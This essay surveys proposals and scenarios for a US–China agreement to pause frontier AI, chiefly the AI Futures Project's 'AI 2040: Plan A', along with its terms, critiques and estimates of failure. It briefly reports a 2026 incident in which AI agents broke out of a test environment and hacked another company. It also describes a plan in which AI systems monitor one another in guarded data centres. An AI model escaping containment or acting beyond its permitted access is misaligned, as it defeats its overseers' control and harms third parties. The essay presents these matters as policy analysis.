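# Scenarios for an international agreement to pause frontier AI development, and what makes a pause succeed in them

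## What a pause agreement is and what a scenario can show

A pause agreement commits governments to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but since 2025 researchers have written stories, draft treaties, role-playing games and mathematical models in which governments try to reach one. These works differ on which governments would sign, what they would give up, and whether they would comply.

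### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The term has no fixed minimum capability level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it only as particularly capable general-purpose AI. A pause agreement therefore has to set its own measure of which systems count as frontier AI.

Most proposals rely on measuring compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the calculations done on them. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros. Compute is only a rough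 guide to capability, because better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same number of FLOP. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because an automated training process produces the system's behaviour, rather than engineers writing it line by line. The process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation.

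Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Most pause proposals are motivated by the fear of a superintelligence that is not aligned and that people can no longer correct. Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that today's methods would lead to such a system and that humanity would not survive it. Other experts are less sure, but in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

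An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems. Whether the loop accelerates after full automation depends on r, the "returns to research effort". If r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and it accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose work the paper cites, estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

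A lot depends on that "no other bottleneck" condition. Experiments need chips, a large training run can take three months or more, and some research tasks may resist automation. Still, the first half of the loop has begun. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues report, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

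### Why one country does not stop alone

A government can order its own companies to stop, but not companies in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they explain why so few people propose a pause by one country as a lasting solution.

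Fear of a rival also discourages governments from pausing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an American government that wants to slow down while its analysts insist that China would carry on. A 2025 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, written as Washington and Beijing were cutting tariffs, attributes the same worry to both governments and calls a treaty the classic solution to such a coordination problem. A treaty can solve it only if each side would rather see both stop than both race, which depends on what each stands to gain or lose. A reader replying to a summary of a treaty proposal by the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, pointed to climate policy, where the largest economies have resisted costs they saw as disproportionate.

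Even two willing governments would need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Without it, each has reason to suspect the other of a covert project, meaning secret AI development that breaks the agreement.

### Halt, managed slowdown, conditional treaty

People use "pause" for three quite different bargains, and a government might accept one of them and reject the others.

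A halt forbids further advances in frontier capability until stated conditions are met. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they accept could take decades.

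A managed slowdown lets AI capability rise up to an agreed limit that changes over time. The leading example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. The plan holds AI at the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035 while the economy absorbs it, according to a summary by the Japanese outlet ITmedia, *Avoiding AI-Driven Ruin Requires a US–China Agreement* (2026). The deal opens with a temporary stop on new models, so the line between a halt and a slowdown depends partly on how long that first stage lasts.

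A conditional treaty restricts AI development only once a system reaches a stated danger level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, audit every model above a compute threshold while it is still being developed. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development stopped.

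A conditional treaty is attractive because it takes effect only when dangerous systems are near. Nobody knows whether they are two years away or ten, and if the answer is ten, such a treaty delays development much less than an immediate halt would. A president who would never sign a halt lasting decades might sign this. But the treaty then depends entirely on the test that triggers it, and Scholefield and colleagues concede that evaluation is an immature science. Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. And if an intelligence explosion compresses years of progress into months, the finding of unacceptable risk could arrive with very little time left to act on it.

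All three forms need an exit condition, a test stated in the agreement for when to relax or end its limits. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement with such a condition. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so.

### Who controls what

The leaders of the United States and China appear in nearly every scenario, because most frontier development happens there. They can make laws that bind their companies, direct the intelligence services that would look for cheating, and punish others. Scher and colleagues make the two governments the first members of the council that would run the agreement they propose.

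AI companies control the models and, equally important, information about how far the work has gone. Developers use their newest systems internally first, so a government could learn late that automated research has taken off. Chan and colleagues therefore want mandatory reporting on automated research. Company leaders also face the same dilemma as governments, on a smaller scale. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

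Chip makers control the input that is easiest to count. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that would require chip makers and sellers to report where each chip goes. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could refuse customers who lack a licence for a large training run.

Development could continue in other states, some of which control parts of the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to bring nearly all of these states into the agreement, offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if those fail. That is optimistic, though less so than expecting the United States and China to agree in the first place.

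The public can influence leaders by voting in some countries and by applying pressure in most. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm. Several scenarios therefore depend on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI incident that changes what leaders believe or are willing to do.

### What each kind of exercise can show

An assumption is something an author puts in to get the argument or story going, such as the 2029 deal in *Plan A*. An estimate is a judgement, based on the available evidence, of how large or how likely something is, such as the six-month American lead. An observation is something that someone saw happen, such as the signing of the 2025 statement. These are hard to tell apart in a well-told story, because an author can write "38% likely" in a footnote but has to make the event either happen or not happen in the narrative.

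A forecast describes what its authors expect to happen. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time, without trying to reach a particular ending, and arrived at one in which the race continues. They then wrote a second ending, a slowdown, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown should carry less weight as a prediction because they chose its direction in advance. The year in the title was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

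Government planners use stories differently, to test a policy against several possible futures. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds five futures from six uncertainties, including how far nations will cooperate. It does not assess how likely each future is, so officials cannot use it to judge whether a pause is probable.

A scenario that recommends a policy assumes that someone adopts it and shows what happens next. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out *Plan A* but does not expect them to, and its predictions cover only the effects of adopting the plan. The story is therefore not evidence that the United States and China will sign an agreement. Writing a scenario can, however, expose missing steps. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, also by the AI Futures Project, describes one case. While writing a scene in which the two countries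 agree to a pause before AI reaches superhuman coding ability, the group realised that a robust deal would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and its policy priorities changed too.

The same essay offers a useful test for such stories, which is whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others do. A treaty that holds only because a rival overlooks a chance to cheat fails this test. One reader objected that the test doesn't work for leaders who act on ego or whim. That objection is fair, and it applies to pessimistic stories as well as hopeful ones. The AI Futures Project itself warns that people rate easily imagined events as more likely. It regards a plausible story as a minimum standard for a policy, well short of proof.

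A draft treaty has to set exact limits, such as how many FLOP are allowed and how many chips a person may keep outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues set the chip limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, or about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices. With details like these, a reader can check whether the treaty's duties fit together or leave gaps. A draft doesn't show whether anyone would sign it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

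In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in an unfolding scenario. No single author decides what everyone does, and a player who represents the Chinese government has a reason to look for a loophole that a lone writer might miss. But players may not act as real governments or companies would, because they risk nothing and their choices depend on the briefing and on who else is taking part.

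A formal model sacrifices realism to make clear which conclusions follow from its assumptions. In models of an intelligence explosion, for example, progress accelerates if the parameter r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept this, so the remaining disagreement is about the value of r. Given the payoffs from racing and stopping, a game theory model can show exactly when two rivals would prefer to stop, but not whether real leaders see those payoffs.

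| Work | Authors | Date | Kind | Is a pause reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Scholefield and colleagues | March 2025 | Proposal for a conditional treaty | Not depicted; the authors list provisions |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Forecast in story form | A slowdown in one ending, a race in the other |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Draft treaty for a halt | Assumed, so that the authors can work out its terms |
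| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Scenarios for policy planning | No agreed pause in the five outlines; progress slows in two |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Recommendation in story form | Yes, by assumption, in 2029 |

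## How the United States and China reach a deal in AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence by ten years. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, explained the plot and the reasoning behind it in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, gives his own account on Astral Codex Ten.

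### From 2027 to the 2028 election

In 2027, the first year of the story, AI agents are better than today's and the companies earn more money, but no company has fully automated even coding. During 2028 AI disrupts several professions roughly as it disrupts software engineering now. Kokotajlo describes engineers who still have jobs, often well-paid, but spend much of their time managing AI agents that can't yet manage themselves. The effects on the labour market start to show, and AI becomes the main topic of the 2028 presidential election.

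The government also has a series of frights, which Alexander calls "Mythos moments" after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed officials in 2026. Kokotajlo recalls how quickly policy changed that year. An administration that had opposed almost all AI regulation issued an order to restrict exports of Claude and stop its deployment, because it feared that users could get round the model's safeguards. He also points to July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In Alexander's telling, the American government comes to the negotiating table without a disaster, after several incidents convince it that events are getting out of control.

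Kokotajlo thinks real events will probably move somewhat faster than in the scenario. His median estimate is that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the deal in his story.

### The choice in 2029

The new president has five broad options. Under Plan D, for "default", the companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can, and the government helps them in order to beat China. Plan C adds only as many safety rules as the American lead allows, which means a delay of a few months at most. In Plan B, the United States also sabotages Chinese projects to gain more time. Plan S shuts AI development down altogether, and Plan A is the deal with China.

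AI 2040 also includes short stories for Plans B, C and D, in which the two governments negotiate but fail to reach a deal because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. The two countries then race. In Plan A, they reach a deal because the United States accepts Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The scenarios usefully draw attention to American compliance, since American debate tends to dwell on whether China would cheat. But the American refusal is an assumption of the stories, and real talks could fail for many other reasons.

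### The terms

The agreement begins with a complete stop of about six months in 2029, while the two countries set up ways to monitor each other. Existing data centres keep serving customers during this time, because technicians fit them with devices that prevent large training runs. Companies then build new data centres, open to inspection from the start, where training can resume.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they do. Alexander considers this part easy, since the companies are all in the United States, in China, or in "client states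 kept on very short leashes".

Finding the chips that already exist is harder, though most of them sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the chip makers' sales records. The two countries would then move the chips to declared data centres, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could see what the other's chips are doing. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% for a possible covert project.

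The deal only works if each government knows where its own chips are, which is why Kokotajlo worries about smuggling. Chinese buyers have smuggled in chips to get around American export controls, so the Chinese government might sincerely want a deal and still be unable to account for all the chips on its territory. The US government would assume that China was hiding the missing chips. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

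The most unusual term is total research transparency. Companies would have to publish how they build their frontier models, including the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Conversations with customers would stay private. So would the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that a terrorist could not download a model and strip out its safeguards. Kokotajlo expects that outside scientists could then spot dangerous practices, the public could learn what values a company puts into its AI systems, and other companies and countries could catch up, which would make an AI monopoly less likely. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he replied that he did not trust ordinary auditors.

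Each government regulates its own companies, with no global regulator above them, and can see what the other's companies are doing and what the other's regulators permit. If one side is alarmed, it complains, bargains or threatens until the other changes course. Kokotajlo compares this to how American and Soviet staff coordinated during the Second World War, when the two countries spied on each other and still planned campaigns together. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a treaty that leaders sign once and leave.

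That is a loose arrangement, and a critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* One of the scenario's authors replied there that the AI Futures Project team had debated how much structure to impose. The team settled on transparency and the ability to destroy each other's new compute, and left everything else to case-by-case bargaining. The author offered to adopt any better international structure that someone proposed, and argued that even the loose version would be a significant improvement. That may be true, but Alexander describes a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate and time. If they have firmly agreed only on transparency, they would have to negotiate every increase in that ceiling, and each negotiation could fail.

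Washington and Beijing consult other states from the start, and within a year or two most major countries have joined a body called the Consortium. In exchange for following the rules, they get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, but Kokotajlo thinks the deal can't remain bilateral, because other countries will build AI too and large parts of the chip supply chain lie outside the United States and China. He admits that Plan A "handwave[s]" over how these negotiations would go.

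### Why each side signs, and what it gives up

Kokotajlo thinks the danger of losing control of AI should be reason enough for anyone to sign the deal. He also offers arguments to American officials who doubt that danger. If they want the United States to beat China because the United States is a democracy, they should want it to remain one. A president or company chief who commands an army of superintelligences might no longer need voters. Even someone who hopes to hold that power could lose the struggle for it. And countries that see a rival about to gain overwhelming power might go to war to prevent it.

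Alexander gives a simpler explanation for why China agrees. Chinese leaders have similar worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, and they are also losing the race, so a deal that enforces a tie would leave them better off than continuing to race.

Kokotajlo himself is more cautious. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously at present and believe their position will improve with time. As long as they hold both views, he says, they probably won't want a deal. More incidents like the Hugging Face attack might change their minds about the danger. Or they might conclude that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind, and that superintelligence will arrive before their long-term strengths can help them. Even six months in which only the United States had superintelligence could then seem intolerable to them.

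When asked which side was less likely to end up wanting a deal, Kokotajlo said probably the United States, though he did not hold the view strongly. He expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese, but a country in the lead is also more likely to think that things are going fine.

The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because research transparency lets everyone learn how to build the best models. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China. He also doubts that the United States loses much by it at the moment, since he assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American companies and already get the secrets. In exchange, the United States keeps some of its advantage in compute. China has to accept that disadvantage, let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and publish its companies' research.

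The compute advantage is worth less than it seems, however, because both countries work under the same capability ceiling. Extra chips mostly give the United States more copies of AI systems that China can also build. The deal limits even that benefit. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, after ten years the United States would have grown about nine times as much as China and could easily crush it. The two governments therefore agree to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. They also cap compute, with tradable permits, to hold that growth to one doubling of the economy a year.

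### From the early 2030s to 2040

From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train steadily better models under the rising ceiling, and people everywhere can use them. "AI 2040: Plan A" lets capability rise partly out of doubt that a deal which only forbids things would last, and partly for the benefits. By 2032 or 2033 economic output is growing at about 85% a year. AI soon takes over most office work, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizens' dividend" replaces their wages. According to Alexander, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in prices.

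The two countries then stop again once AI systems match or beat top human experts. ITmedia's summary has AI at this level from 2030, while Alexander puts the stop in the mid-2030s and Kokotajlo spoke of the late 2030s. The accounts agree that the plan stops at this level because such systems are capable enough to transform the economy but probably weak enough for people to contain, even if not fully aligned. The companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

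Vast numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment. The second stop ends when they solve it, and the plan allows the stop to continue indefinitely if they don't. In the story they succeed by around 2040. Humans then give the AI systems final authority over a few critical matters, including nuclear weapons, while governments continue to make ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the quick timing is only for narrative flow. He thinks that if the AI systems say they need until 2100 to be sure superintelligence will be safe, people should give them that time.

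### What the authors assume and what they predict

Alexander openly states the main assumption, which is that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart it whenever they have reason to. The scenario therefore assumes a president who proposes the deal and good American decisions over the next decade, but China's agreement is a prediction of how its leaders would respond to such an offer. Alexander says this is one of the points the authors spent the most time trying to justify.

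Kokotajlo makes much the same distinction between recommendation and prediction, though a few details fall between the two. In the story, for example, the United States pays foreigners a smaller dividend than its own citizens. AI 2040: Plan A recommends paying a dividend and giving foreign aid, but the low amount for foreigners is only a guess at what politicians would accept.

Many readers still found it hard to tell which was which. Richard Ngo, who had criticised the plan during its development, made this complaint in the essay *Selective Optimism*, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo concedes that the group could have been clearer. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objected that the detail of such a story can make it seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the group agreed that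 the plan would "obviously never happen exactly" as written, but defended the value of planning.

Alexander admits that readers may be sceptical about America's political will, and says that the scenario's excuse is trustworthy AI forecasters, which advise voters and politicians on what each policy would lead to. That might help to explain good decisions in the mid-2030s, but it does little to explain the decision to sign in 2029, when such tools would still be much weaker. For that decision, "AI 2040: Plan A" relies on alarming incidents, an election about AI and an unusually wise president.

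They do not think this combination is likely. According to 80,000 Hours, they put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20%. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), gives the individual authors' estimates as 3 to 15%. The two ranges may differ because of what counts as "something like it". Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, and so is making the companies go much slower than they could. He guesses that total research transparency is the least likely part.

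He still thinks the odds justify the work, because what is politically possible can change fast. He gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, whose wartime alliance seemed out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Mowshowitz compares the plan to the lockdowns and huge cash payments of 2020, which almost nobody would have predicted that January. But in both cases governments were responding to a disaster that had already begun, whereas in Plan A they have to act on warnings. Kokotajlo reports that players in the group's tabletop exercises sometimes agree to a global shutdown, but usually after it is too late.

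### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo changed his mind after publication and now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, then inviting China to match it in return for concessions. He thinks this order is more plausible and a better strategy. A government that is already holding back its own industry has some credibility when it asks a rival to do the same. It also gets the safety benefits immediately. If the United States waits for a treaty, a breakthrough inside one of the companies could start an intelligence explosion during the negotiations.

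One objection is that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. Kokotajlo answers that much of China's progress depends on America's, so Chinese developers would have less to copy. They copy American ideas, probably benefit from espionage, and use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes what the first step might look like. It came out a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their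 compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making their models more capable. Another option would prevent companies from using an AI system to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training.

The AI Futures Project's preferred system would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with full access to a company would estimate the chance that its work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government might order the company to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high; American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group also thinks that even 1% a month could be extremely difficult to achieve during an intelligence explosion, and that companies would put pressure on the assessors.

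The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if only American companies stopped, because China would lose its best source of ideas. Scher and colleagues guessed that catching up would take about six months. If China came too close, the United States could speed up again. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, so the group wants domestic regulation to lead to one as early as possible.

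This order of events makes bargaining harder. Kokotajlo gives two reasons for China to sign, one of which is that it realizes it cannot catch up. An American slowdown makes catching up look easier, so Beijing might decide to wait. Kokotajlo accepts that the slowdown would help China a little, and he would open negotiations alongside it rather than afterwards. The United States would keep its advantage in compute, but the approach relies more heavily on Chinese leaders being afraid of AI itself.

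### Whether any bargain suits both capitals

Friedman argues that AI 2040: Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the research and who sets the limit on AI development. China would like Plan A because it gets algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but those are the terms the United States would be most likely to reject. China would see a deal that kept the United States decisively ahead as containment. Inspectors can check compliance, but each country would still need a reason to stay in the deal.

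A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that slowing America could be a goal in itself for China, which would gain from signing even if it cheated and its covert project failed. Mowshowitz cites a commentator named Yishan, who thinks that China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. If Yishan is right, Mowshowitz says, there are probably no terms that both governments would prefer to no deal. He still considers the question open, because many agreements have looked impossible until the pressure was great enough, and because both countries would have so much to gain from this one.

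Kokotajlo replies that the terms are negotiable, and that anyone who finds the plan too generous to China can ask for more in return, such as a larger advantage in compute. This answers the complaint that the plan strikes the wrong balance, but it doesn't show that any balance would be acceptable to both governments. That depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Leaders who expect a catastrophe would give up a lot of relative power to avoid it, while leaders who think the danger is remote could end the talks over each side's share of the chips.

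Friedman doubts that understanding the danger would be enough to make China agree. He criticises AI 2040: Plan A for treating Chinese disagreement as a lack of information that events will correct. He thinks Party leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a consortium that exposes their research, limits their military and loosens the Party's grip. That is a judgement about China's interests, not a finding, but Kokotajlo's view that Beijing may come round has no stronger evidence behind it. Neither writer cites Chinese leaders weighing such an offer.

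The American government also faces obstacles at home. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, so that America can suddenly command its industry as China does, and China becomes as open to audit as America. Starting with domestic regulation would partly address these obstacles, since the United States would settle some of its legal fights before negotiating abroad, though the AI Futures Project expects some of its domestic proposals to need congressional approval.

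Friedman also objects to the treatment of smaller countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and would demand security guarantees or exemptions. Plan A would place some new Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could destroy them if the deal failed. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to that. Kokotajlo's answer is to pick another country that wants the money and influence.

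Friedman would begin with much smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and would treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. This gradual approach is the more sensible way to build trust if superintelligence is decades away, but there may not be time for it if Kokotajlo is right about 2028.

### Whether leaders would connect AI with China

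A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would ever start bargaining. The plan requires them to believe that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China, but the reader thinks most politicians see the two issues as unrelated. The reader also argues that politicians don't reliably put the most important problem first, since the United States has gone to war with Iran and intervened in Venezuela even though the reader considers China its most important foreign policy challenge.

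Ngo makes a related argument that domestic concerns might drive AI policy in each country more than the race does. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and calls the scenario "too DC-brained". It assumes that America can't regulate until China does, although much of the American public already wants strict regulation whatever other countries do. Mowshowitz disagrees with Ngo. He dislikes the language of a race, but thinks people in Washington would dismiss any plan that ignored it.

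Officials may bring up China whenever someone proposes to regulate AI, and still not think of negotiating with China when they want to make AI safer. If the United States regulates at home first, its leaders don't have to think of negotiating at the start, but they do have to within about a year, before China catches up.

### Why not take over the companies?

The same reader thinks that AI 2040: Plan A left out an obvious option, a government takeover of the AI companies. In the story, both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI during the campaign. The reader expects the simplest idea to win such a contest, and considers seizing unpopular companies the simplest. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, and it has nationalised companies before. The reader argues that a president who believes in superintelligence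 would hardly leave it in private hands, and that one who doesn't believe in it has no reason to make a deal with China.

Kokotajlo argues that keeping several competing companies prevents anyone from gaining too much power. If their methods are public, neither a chief executive nor a president can secretly train AI systems to serve his own ends. He has suggested that any law giving the government power over AI should also let a congressional committee or the Supreme Court oversee the president's decisions. These are good reasons for a government not to take over the companies, but they don't make a takeover less likely. "AI 2040: Plan A" can omit a takeover because it assumes that America chooses well.

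A government takeover of the laboratories would not necessarily rule out an agreement with China. A president who controlled the laboratories could order them to stop more easily than one who had to regulate them. Publishing their research would be much harder, because the government would be giving a rival the secrets of its own programme.

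## What could break the Plan A deal, by its authors' estimates

AI 2040: Plan A gives the deal roughly an even chance of surviving ten years in working order. It also gives estimates for two kinds of failure. A covert project could overtake the deal, or the deal could break down, either by collapsing openly or by decaying badly enough to bring back serious danger. These estimates are judgements by a few people who know the plan well, and no agreement of this kind exists to test them against.

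### How a covert project could win

A cheating government has to get chips, hide them somewhere with enough electricity, and use them for AI research. In a side story by the AI Futures Project, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group worked out how much power the site would need, how smuggled chips would reach it, and how fast research would go with that many chips. The secret researchers would have to avoid discovery while they trained better models, used them to speed up their own work, and tried to reach superintelligence before the open projects did.

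A covert project would lose to the open projects if both went as fast as they could. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of it is used for AI research and development. The covert project under the power station has about 500,000, so the open projects have roughly 200 times as much compute for research. But the open projects have promised not to go as fast as they can, and in the mid-2030s they stop raising capability altogether, so a covert project could catch up by working for long enough. Kokotajlo thinks the leftover chips are too few to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, though they could do a great deal over decades. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary, the authors assume it will be ten years before compute that nobody can track becomes feasible.

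The figures for hidden chips are easy to confuse because they are shares of different things. Under the plan, the two governments could track down and bring under inspection 98.5% of existing AI chips. The other 1.5% would have many owners, presumably including small companies and universities that aren't hiding anything. The authors' median estimate is that China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI-relevant compute to a single secret purpose, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. They assume that China begins a year before the deal and cheats competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. Half a percent of the world's compute at the start of 2029 would equal about a million H100s, twice what the project under the power station has.

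Smugglers have already moved chips on this scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these. Most of the chips are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, and by 2029 they would be old and a tiny part of the world's total. Still, the median is higher than the number in the side story, and the smuggling happened while the United States was trying to prevent it. The 0.5% estimate therefore depends on American enforcement improving.

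The 20% figure is one author's rough estimate of the probability that a covert project overtakes the open projects, or comes close enough to force them to abandon their limits. It covers covert projects by the United States as well as China, and allows for the possibility that neither government tries. The same author guesses that the United States could divert a similar share of compute, though the group has studied that case less closely.

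The side story has a lower figure. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes it as giving the secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and making fast enough progress. Both estimates can be right, because the lower one covers a single project in a single story and counts only an outright win. But the choice of what to count changes the estimate by a factor of two or more. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) also reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

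The deal would be easier to break if it started later. In the story, the governments sign about a year before AI systems fully automate coding. If they waited until automated research was already under way, a covert project could begin with models that were nearly good enough to improve themselves, and it would need far fewer chips to do the remaining research.

Some people think a small hidden cluster would be enough to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo replies that if such a cluster could do it in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months with the compute they already have, so anyone who fears covert projects should fear the present race even more. That is a good reason not to prefer the race, but it doesn't make the deal any safer, because a cluster that powerful would still beat rivals who had agreed to pause.

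A reader of the plan calculated that the hidden chips could run at least 1.5 million simulated human brains, using a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents from the authors' analysis and assuming that each brain takes a million billion operations a second. One of the authors replied that the 1.5 million figure doesn't yet account for detection. He added that the plan deliberately relies on more compute for progress, because governments can guard it, and holds back new algorithms, because they leak. The reader had also asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the banned algorithms. Having few colleagues and few chips for experiments would slow secret researchers down, but they would be working without inspectors.

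### An even chance of lasting ten years

The authors consider breakdown much more likely than a successful covert project. They estimate a 50% chance or so that the deal collapses or degrades significantly within its first ten years; Friedman gives a more precise figure of roughly 48%. This includes deals that remain formally in force while inspections or limits weaken, so the chance of a return to an all-out race is lower.

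Kokotajlo described several ways the deal could break down. A country might continue dangerous research despite everyone's threats and pleas. It might stop letting others see into its data centres, so that they assume the worst. Or the two powers might fall out over something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

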